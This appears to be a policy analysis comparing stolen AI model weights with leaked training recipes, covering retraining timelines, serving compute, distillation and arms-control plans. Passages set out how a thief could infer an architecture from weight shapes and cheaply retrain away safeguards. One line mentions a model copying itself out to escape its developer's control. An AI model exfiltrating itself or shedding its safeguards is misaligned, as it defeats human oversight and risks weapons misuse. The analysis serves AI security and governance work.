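The best test would be for outsiders to retrain a large model whose developer had published everything, including the data. Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon are suitable, but anyone can download their finished weights, so there is little reason to pay for retraining them. Repeating the Olmo 3 run would cost $2.75 million and mostly confirm what people already expect.

Small models need little enough compute that their training can be repeated many times. Van der Wal and colleagues did 45 training runs using the open recipe for the Pythia models. Some of the original developers took part, so these runs provide little evidence of the mistakes outsiders would make. But the results were consistent, which suggests that a recipe that includes the code and the data leaves out nothing essential.

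Developers more often use an open recipe as a starting point for a better model. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, partly through distillation. Public methods and other models' outputs appear to have been enough for a capable team to catch up at that size, but the result doesn't show that they would be enough at frontier scale.

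### Meta and xAI: chips, people and results

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta had plenty of chips and data and had already trained Llama 3.1 405B. It could also read DeepSeek's detailed report on V3, although that came out only about three months before Llama 4, probably too late to change much of the design. Poor technical choices and poor management are therefore more likely causes than a shortage of chips, data or published methods, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

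Meta responded by setting up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in mid-2025 and offering very high pay to recruit researchers from competing companies. In April 2026, about nine months later, Epoch AI still described the company's next-generation model, code-named Avocado, as unreleased. A reorganised team can evidently take most of a year to produce a new model, even with experienced people and a huge number of chips. Meta was trying to design a better model rather than copy one, so a rival with a recipe could be faster.

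xAI is a more encouraging example for newcomers. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading groups. It released Grok-3 less than two years later, about five and a half months after its first 100,000 chips were running in Memphis. No company had given it a recipe, but its founders brought years of experience.

Epoch AI thinks xAI probably used compute inefficiently in training Grok 3 and Grok 4. If so, xAI made up for weaker methods with more chips. A more efficient recipe would have been valuable to xAI, mainly because it could have reached the same result with a smaller training run.

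Experienced staff cost much less than the run itself. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, so 20 of them would cost $7 million a year, compared with $160 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. People who have led large runs cost far more, and a government may be unable to hire them if it can't offer such salaries or if they don't want to live in its country.

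### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these cases mix several possible causes, but some rule out one or more of them.

| Case | What the team lacked | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | OpenAI's filtered text and practice at this scale | Missing data and missing skill both mattered |
| GRPO and DAPO | DeepSeek's exact settings | Missing details alone can cost 20 points on a test |
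| Distilled copies of R1 | DeepSeek's training examples | Outsiders can replace missing data if they can use the original model |
| Llama 4 | nothing obvious | Good resources don't guarantee a good model |
| xAI | an established organisation | Experienced people and many chips can make up for a late start |

A leaked recipe would help most in a case like DAPO's. It would help less if the obstacle were missing data, and hardly at all if it were bad management. The time saved also depends on how quickly a rival could have found the missing details without the leak. The ByteDance team found its remedies in no more than eight weeks, but each experiment used little compute. At frontier scale, a rival could run far fewer experiments, so the same list of remedies would be much more valuable.

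## What stolen weights provide and how soon

A rival with only a recipe has to train for months before it has a model. A thief with the weights skips the training, but still needs enough chips to hold them and software that does the model's calculations in the right order. Getting the model running might take a day with the developer's own code, but could take months without it if the architecture is unfamiliar.

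### Working out the architecture

RAND suggested that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. A weights file is a list of tensors, which are tables of numbers that each have a shape and usually a name. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* thinks the sizes and order of the tensors might be enough to guess what the layers are. Some files also include details of the architecture.

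In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, a table of about 128,000 by 16,384 must be the one that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Its dimensions are the size of the vocabulary and the width of the model. Nearly the same group of tables then appears in each of the 126 layers.

Some settings can't be determined from the shapes of the weight matrices. In a mixture-of-experts model, the thief can count the sub-networks but can't see how many process each token. The activation function, a simple formula applied inside each layer, usually has no weights. The thief has to guess such settings, run the model on ordinary text and keep the values that give the best predictions. If five settings had six plausible values each and each test took a minute, one copy of the model could try all 7,776 combinations in about five and a half days.

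A guess can also be slightly wrong, and an error that small is harder to notice. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Han and Han, 2024) reports that public code for Google's Gemma models used the exact form of the GELU activation function instead of the approximation it should have used. For an input of 1, the two forms give 0.8413 and 0.8412. A model with an error like this still works, though perhaps slightly worse than it should.

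Trial and error is much less useful if the architecture includes a step that outsiders have never seen. Inkling, a trillion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, sends every token through two shared sub-networks and six of 256 others. According to vLLM, which makes free software for running models, the two shared sub-networks are included in the scoring that picks the six but can't be picked. A thief could probably tell from the shapes of the weights that two sub-networks were unusual, but would have to think of this scoring rule before testing it.

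Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion guesses that working from named tensors alone could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the model contains. That range is too wide to be useful for planning. The commenter considers this situation unrealistic, because someone who can take the weights can probably take important parts of the code too. Banerjee likewise expects such a thief to already have many of the developer's algorithmic secrets.

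### How quickly outsiders have run other people's models

The best-known leak is of Meta's LLaMA. Meta had described the model in a paper and was giving researchers access on request. On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). On 10 March, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running the model on a MacBook. Willison used it that night to run the version with 7 billion parameters on a laptop, as he describes in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023). Others ran the model on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, by 12 March and on a phone by 13 March, though the phone took 26 seconds per token.

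Mixtral is a slightly closer match for a thief's position than LLaMA, which was small and had a public architecture. According to Willison in *Mixtral of experts*, the French company Mistral posted a link to an 87-gigabyte file without explanation on 8 December 2023 and published a description three days later. Outside developers wrote *MixtralKit*, unofficial code that runs the original files on two GPUs. The file's name, Mixtral-8x7b-32kseqlen, gave them some clues about the number of sub-networks and the longest text the model accepts.

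Much larger models now run on the day of release if their design is familiar. Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 reuses the Qwen 3.5 architecture, so existing software needed no changes to its architecture code, according to vLLM (2026).

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took more work. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that its new design broke most of the assumptions built into serving software. In one early version of the code, a slightly wrong formula made the model's internal memory drift while every output still looked correct. The first working version generated 44 tokens a second for a single user, and many improvements raised this to 112. K3 still ran on the day Moonshot published the weights, but a thief would not have the help with the software that Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD had been giving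 since before the release (vLLM, 2026).

Outsiders struggled to rebuild Gemma 3n, a small model that Google previewed in 2025 as a compiled file, already translated into low-level operations. SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n* describes one programmer's attempt to reconstruct the design with help from Claude and Gemini. The programmer identified several parts but did not produce a version that ran. In *gemma-3n-E2B-prototype-pytorch*, h4shy converted a preview file and warned that the result was "not readily functional". These were hobby projects, and the programmers had little reason to finish them once the model reached the common software libraries on 26 June (Hugging Face, 2025).

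| What the thief holds | Closest public cases | Time to a working model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the developer's serving code | LLaMA | a day to a week |
| Weights only, familiar architecture | Mixtral, Qwen3.8 | a few days to two weeks |
| Weights only, new architecture | Kimi K3, Gemma 3n | one to six months, possibly at lower quality |

The times are rough estimates for a skilled team that already has suitable chips. The estimate in the last row is the least certain because no public case matches it closely.

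Running a model on different chips can add to the delay. Inkling did not run on AMD's chips at release because its new attention method needed a specially written routine for them. This is less of a problem for familiar designs. Smith reports in *Project Update* that vLLM supports more than 100 model architectures, as well as chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei.

The thief also has to check that the copy works as well as the original. The vLLM team checked its version of Inkling by comparing its scores on several tests with reference scores. A thief could send the same questions to the stolen copy and to the developer's commercial service and compare the answers, but only if the developer has released the model.

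### How many chips it takes to serve the model

Running a model requires at least enough chips to hold its weights in memory. At one byte per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Rounding the weights to four bits halves the size, so eight H100s are enough, with some memory left for users' conversations. The rounding need not make the model much worse. On two sets of maths problems, a four-bit version of Qwen3.8 scored at least as well as the eight-bit one.

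Published requirements match this arithmetic. Four of Nvidia's GB200 chips can serve Inkling, and vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists eight H200s or eight H20s for that model, which also has about a trillion parameters. The weights of Kimi K3, a larger model, are 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than the memory of eight B200s, according to Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of the newer B300s or at least 16 B200s.

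An eight-chip H100 server costs about $250,000 to buy and install, or $16 an hour to rent at $2 per chip. Retraining a model like the best public ones takes about 70,000 H100s running for three months, or nearly 9,000 of these servers. China has many H20 chips, which are better suited to running models than to training them, so a Chinese thief could use them much more effectively with stolen weights than with a recipe.

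One copy of the weights can serve several agents (instances of the model working on separate tasks) at once. Suppose the model has 50 billion active parameters, so each token takes 10^11 FLOP. At 10 percent utilization, an H100 generates about 1,000 tokens a second. If each agent generates 50 tokens a second, one chip can support 20 agents, and the training fleet can support 1.4 million. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025) cites a similar estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run "millions" of copies.

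Long tasks need many more chips, because their memory has to hold everything each agent has read and written. LMSYS replayed real coding sessions, some around 100,000 tokens long, on eight GB300s running Kimi K3. The best setup handled 48 sessions at once, at about 11 tokens a second each. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is 2.4 agents per H100.

| Agents working at once | H100s for short tasks | H100s for long coding sessions |
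|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 420 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4,200 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 42,000 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 420,000 |

The last column is somewhat too high for a trillion-parameter model, because K3 is nearly three times that size. Even so, a thief with 64 H100s could run about 150 long sessions at once, while the full training fleet could run about 170,000. A small group can therefore use a stolen model, but not to do the work of a large company.

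Developers increasingly get better answers by running a model for longer on each task, which makes this difference more important. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Ord argues that this makes stolen weights less attractive to thieves who want to use them on a large scale, since they still have to pay the running costs. Those costs are much less of a deterrent to someone who needs only a few good answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons. Another LessWrong post, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, adds that if two countries have the same model, the one with more chips and power may still outcompete the other.

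### What the thief can do with the model

Banerjee expects attackers to remove a stolen model's safeguards by further training and then use it for purposes such as mass surveillance or weapons development. Changing a large model's behaviour takes very little compute compared with building it. To improve Kimi K3 at maths, LMSYS trained it by reinforcement learning for 12 hours on 64 GB300s, leaving the original weights unchanged and training only a small set of additional ones. The model's score on 30 competition maths problems rose from 43 to 77 percent, although part of the gain may have come from learning to answer within a strict length limit. The run used the equivalent of about 1,900 H100-hours, which would cost less than $10,000 even at the high price Google paid SpaceX. Removing safeguards could take a similar amount of compute.

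A thief that trains its own models can also use the stolen one to write training examples for them, as developers did with DeepSeek-R1. The thief can generate as many examples as its chips allow. The stolen model can help develop later models by writing code and suggesting experiments, too.

Stolen weights don't include the training text, the tasks for reinforcement learning or an explanation of why the developer chose its methods. A reader replying to Banerjee thinks a thief might be able to work out some of the training data from the weights. The reader doubts that a thief could get the model to reveal the developer's methods, because they are probably not in its training data.

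A thief with fewer chips and higher costs than the developer would struggle to sell access to the model. An unreleased model might sell at first, but Banerjee expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model, unless bureaucracy delays the release.

The thief could instead sell the file to another government, which Banerjee thinks might pay $100 million or more. That is less than the $160 million to $300 million it costs to rent chips for retraining, and the buyer would get the model sooner. But Banerjee assumes that only countries competing to build advanced AI would be interested, and they could download an open-weight model that was only slightly worse. They would also have the same trouble profiting from the file or learning from it.

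Some attackers might have motives other than money. Banerjee mentions activists who would publish the weights because they believe AI should be open. A government would be less likely to publish them, since the developer could probably recognise its own model and the theft would damage relations with the developer's country. Banerjee also lists a model that copies itself out to escape its developer's control.

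### How quickly the value falls

A stolen model gives its holder an advantage over the general public only until an equally good one is free to download. The length of that advantage, in months, is roughly

advantage = lag of open-weight models + time until release − time to get the model running

where the lag runs from the original model's release. Suppose the lag is six months. A thief who takes a model on its release day and needs two weeks to run it has an advantage of five and a half months. A rival that gets the recipe on the same day and needs three months to retrain the model has three. If the stolen model is still three months from release, the thief's advantage grows to eight and a half months.

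An unreleased model is also worth more because nobody outside the company can use it. Anyone can already pay to use a released model, so stealing it mainly removes the developer's supervision. If an internal model made research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's example, three months of use would equal 15 months of the thief's normal research, provided the thief had enough chips. Banerjee also points out that developers would tighten security after a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance. That would be a reason to wait for a more valuable model.

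A stolen model keeps its abilities when better models come out, so one that can help someone make a weapon can still do so years later. But it becomes less valuable to anyone competing with newer models, such as a company selling access or a government racing to build the next one.

### Saving one run or part of every run

Stolen weights save the cost of one training run, while a recipe saves part of the cost of every run that uses its methods. The rival in the earlier example, whose methods are a year out of date, would spend $450 million or $960 million to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP. Stolen weights would save it all of that except the small cost of getting the weights working. The recipe would save it $290 million or $800 million, because it would still have to pay $160 million for a run.

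The rival can use the recipe's methods again for its next model, though it would have learned some of them by then anyway. If the saving halves with each new model, the totals are:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Weights | Recipe, one model | Recipe, two models | Recipe, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | $450 million | $290 million | $435 million | $510 million |
| 6-fold | $960 million | $800 million | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion |

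On these assumptions, the recipe becomes worth more than the weights by the second or third model. The comparison leaves out the help a stolen model gives with later research, which could delay or prevent that shift. It also assumes the rival has the chips to keep training large models.

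## Total delay for three kinds of rival

With a complete recipe, a frontier lab with a free cluster would probably need about four months to retrain one of the best public models of 2026. A state-backed lab with 20,000 H100-class chips would need about 14 months, and a rich newcomer with no cluster would need about 19. Any of them could probably get stolen weights running within two weeks if it also had the developer's code or the architecture was familiar.

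### Adding up the steps

The estimates assume that all three rivals retrain the same model. It takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the low estimate, 10^26 in the middle one and 3 × 10^26 in the high one, with a third of the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL). At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the top of the plausible range, the training times in the high estimate would be two-thirds longer.

| Assumption | Frontier lab | State-backed lab | Newcomer |
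|---|---|---|---|
| H100s or equivalents | 100,000 (high estimate: 200,000) | 20,000 | 70,000 (high estimate: 140,000) |
| Utilization in pretraining | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| Utilization in RL | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time for failures and restarts | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The frontier lab and the newcomer use more chips in the high estimate because they would know from the recipe how large the run was. The state-backed lab has no more chips to add. In its middle estimate, pretraining needs 54 million H100-hours, or 16 weeks on 20,000 chips. Failures extend that to nearly 18 weeks.

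The next table gives the low, middle and high estimates for each step, in weeks.

| Step | Frontier lab | State-backed lab | Newcomer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 26 / 52 / 130 | Data for buildings and power, judgement for chip deliveries |
| Data and software | 2 / 4 / 10 | 4 / 8 / 16 | 17 / 26 / 39 (during construction) | Judgement |
| Test runs | 1 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 8 | 4 / 8 / 12 | Judgement |
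| Pretraining | 1 / 4 / 5 | 5 / 18 / 53 | 3 / 10 / 14 | Mostly data |
| RL | 2 / 6 / 9 | 9 / 31 / 92 | 4 / 12 / 18 | Some data, but an assumed utilization and share of compute |
| Final testing | 1 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 | Judgement |
| **Total, weeks** | **7 / 18 / 32** | **21 / 63 / 173** | **38 / 84 / 178** | |
| **Total, months** | **2 / 4 / 7** | **5 / 14 / 40** | **9 / 19 / 41** | |

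The newcomer prepares its data and software while it waits for the cluster, so the row for that work adds nothing to its total. All three rivals build their RL tasks before or during pretraining. The low totals apply if everything goes well and the high totals if everything goes badly, so the true figure is unlikely to be near either end.

The judgement rows are the weakest part of the table. They assume that the frontier lab mainly has to fill gaps, and that the state-backed lab has trained large models before but may have to move the code to different chips. Test runs take little compute, but people need time to read the results and find out what went wrong.

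The Chinese model GLM-5.3 offers a rough check on the RL row. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, and SemiAnalysis quotes the company as saying that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* dates GLM-5.2 to 22 June, so the two releases were less than eight weeks apart. That gap is between the frontier lab's middle and high estimates. However, Z.ai could have started the work before it released GLM-5.2, and its model may need less compute.

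The state-backed lab would probably never carry out the run in the high estimate, because training would take almost three years, far beyond the nine-month limit on worthwhile runs. Even the middle estimate, 49 weeks of training, exceeds that limit. The lab would do better to find more chips, wait for a more efficient recipe or settle for a smaller model.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time from the middle estimate gives these totals, in weeks:

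| Change | Frontier lab | State-backed lab | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 63 | 84 |
| Training compute from low to high | 11–22 | 28–159 | 69–94 |
| Same compute, but almost no RL | 13 | 40 | 76 |
| Data and software from low to high | 16–24 | 59–71 | 84 |
| Hardware from low to high | 18 | 63 | 58–162 |

For the frontier lab, training compute matters most, but preparation matters nearly as much because the lab can give a bigger job more chips. For the state-backed lab, compute matters far more than any other factor. If that lab had Huawei chips that reached only half the assumed utilization, its middle total would rise from 63 weeks to 112.

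The newcomer's total depends mostly on the wait for hardware. Renting a cluster within a month would cut the total to 58 weeks, the same total as with the fastest construction, because the newcomer would then be waiting for its data and software. If it also hired an experienced team, it would finish in about 28 weeks, assuming 70,000 rented chips and the state-backed lab's assumptions for everything else.

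A second leak could also shorten the preparation. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. She said hackers took four terabytes of data, much of it probably usable for training. Such data would help a newcomer with rented chips more than a frontier lab, which needs only a few weeks of preparation.

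### How far the frontier moves in the meantime

Stolen weights would save the frontier lab about four months, the state-backed lab more than a year and the newcomer about a year and a half. But if the thief had only the weights and the model's architecture was unfamiliar, getting the model running could take one to six months, and a frontier lab might retrain it from the recipe just as fast.

Developers now release models more often than any of these rivals could retrain one. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, an average of just over six weeks apart. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 came about ten weeks apart, and three versions of Fable followed in June, August and November. At those rates, OpenAI would release about three models and Anthropic about two while the frontier lab was retraining one. In the 63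 weeks the state-backed lab would need, OpenAI would release about ten and Anthropic about six.

Some releases are small improvements, and some are announced before they are available. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #192* that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, but that nobody could use Carbon yet.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, is a better measure of speed. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise about 5 points during the frontier lab's retraining, 17 during the state-backed lab's and 23 during the newcomer's. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scores 8 points more than GPT-5. Progress may also have sped up. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September, 8 points more than GPT-5.5 had less than five months earlier.

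The original developer is further ahead than its public releases show. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2. A frontier lab that got the recipe for Fable 5.2 in early December 2026 would finish in April 2027, five months after Anthropic had the much better November model.

A close competitor might not bother to retrain the model. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is unlikely to end up with even a month's lead. That is one forum writer's opinion, but if it is right, a competitor's own next model would catch up long before a copy was ready.

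### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models also limit the value of a leak, because a rival can wait for one that is as good. Across all abilities, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average at three months.

The true lag may be somewhat longer. The average gap in 2026 was 8 ECI points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. A range of four to seven months fits all of this.

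In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

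Single tests can give very different results. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but did worse than both at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The US government's testing centre, CAISI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

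All these lags are consistent with the four-month estimate for the frontier lab, but they don't confirm it. Open-weight developers had no complete recipe, which should have made them slower. But they didn't wait for a rival's release before starting work, they had rumours, published papers and their own ideas, and they could train on the answers of the models they were chasing. According to Interconnects, the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at its job.

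### Distillation

Companies often distil their own models, training a small one on the outputs of a larger one. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models this way. A company can also distil a rival's models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had done this to some extent with OpenAI's models.

The dispute is about competitors doing it on a large scale without permission. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek-V4 trained on. That is too little to replace pretraining, but the number of exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach smaller models to reason like R1.

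Toner told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't "steal" a whole model. Public information doesn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese companies, and she thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation isn't legally model theft, because the distiller gets only the kind of answers any customer can get, not the weights or the code. That makes a trade secret claim hard to win, though using false accounts to get around a ban could break US computer fraud law.

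Sokhansanj also doubts how much distillation matters, because DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges and still makes some of China's best models. This is weak evidence, since the Light-R1 project matched DeepSeek's own distilled model with about 80,000 examples. A developer could have learned a lot from 150,000 well-chosen exchanges.

The open-weight lag is a poor guide to how long followers would take to match an unreleased model. They would probably take longer, because they cannot distill a model that nobody outside the company can query.

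### How much time isolating the weights buys

Suppose a developer's recipe leaks but its weights stay safe. A rival can then retrain the model or wait for an equally good open-weight one, whichever is faster. Compared with losing the weights as well, the developer gains

time bought = shorter of (retraining time, wait for an equal open-weight model) − time to get stolen weights running

The table uses the middle retraining estimates, a six-month open-weight lag and two weeks to run stolen weights.

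| | Frontier lab | State-backed lab | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe leaks on release day | 16 weeks | 24 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Recipe leaks three months before release | 16 weeks | 37 weeks | 37 weeks |

For a frontier lab, 16 weeks is probably an overestimate. The low retraining estimate gives a delay of only five weeks, and if the lab is a month behind, its own next model reduces the gain to about two weeks. Isolation therefore delays a close competitor by weeks, and a frontier lab that has fallen further behind by perhaps a few months.

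Isolation delays the state-backed lab by about five to nine months, and by 19 weeks even on the low estimate of the lab's retraining time. Isolation matters most against this rival because its 20,000 chips are too few to retrain the model quickly but enough to run about 48,000 long coding sessions with a stolen copy. The newcomer would be delayed just as long, but it has no cluster and couldn't use stolen weights on that scale until it rented one.

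Isolation delays rivals longer if open-weight models fall further behind. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether these models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open-weight developers may also become more careful. In August, Z.ai was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios. If the lag were a year, isolating the weights of a newly released model would delay the state-backed lab by 50 weeks.

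Isolation can also delay the developer's own work. Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That six-week delay is more than a third of the time that isolation gains against a frontier lab in the table. But Anthropic also wanted the time for alignment work, and better security should protect later models too.

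Isolating the weights does little to protect the recipe. According to Toner, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology. In October 2026, Mowshowitz reported that security testers had used flaws in other companies' software to break into Anthropic's Slack, where its staff discuss their work.

### Does Plan A still work?

Low training compute also matters for arms control. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, proposes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI down (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The two countries would monitor large clusters and have companies publish nearly all their algorithms. In effect, everyone would have the recipe, and safety would depend on nobody having enough unmonitored chips to use it.

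backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is very bad news for this plan. If a frontier model takes so little compute, unmonitored chips could soon be enough to train a dangerous one, and perhaps already are. Another commenter in the thread, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects are easier than the plan assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long.

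Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that matching Fable 5.0 would take 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

A training requirement of 10^26 FLOP is not much protection. The plan allows for a secret Chinese project with about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, that would have been 60,000 to 80,000 H100 equivalents, about enough to finish the middle estimate's training in three months. A project with only 20,000 chips would need nearly a year for training alone and would have to stay hidden throughout.

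Published algorithms would also keep reducing the compute needed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that, under the plan, companies would publish even the methods that regulators considered too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once. According to IT之家, McCandlish, speaking about regulation in general, wants rules based on a model's abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well as the size of a single run.

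Plan A would have governments slow algorithmic progress. If they failed and methods kept improving sixfold a year, a run that takes 20,000 H100s today would take about 3,300 after one year and 560 after two. Inspectors would then have to find clusters too small to fall under the new American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, which applies at about 760 H100s.
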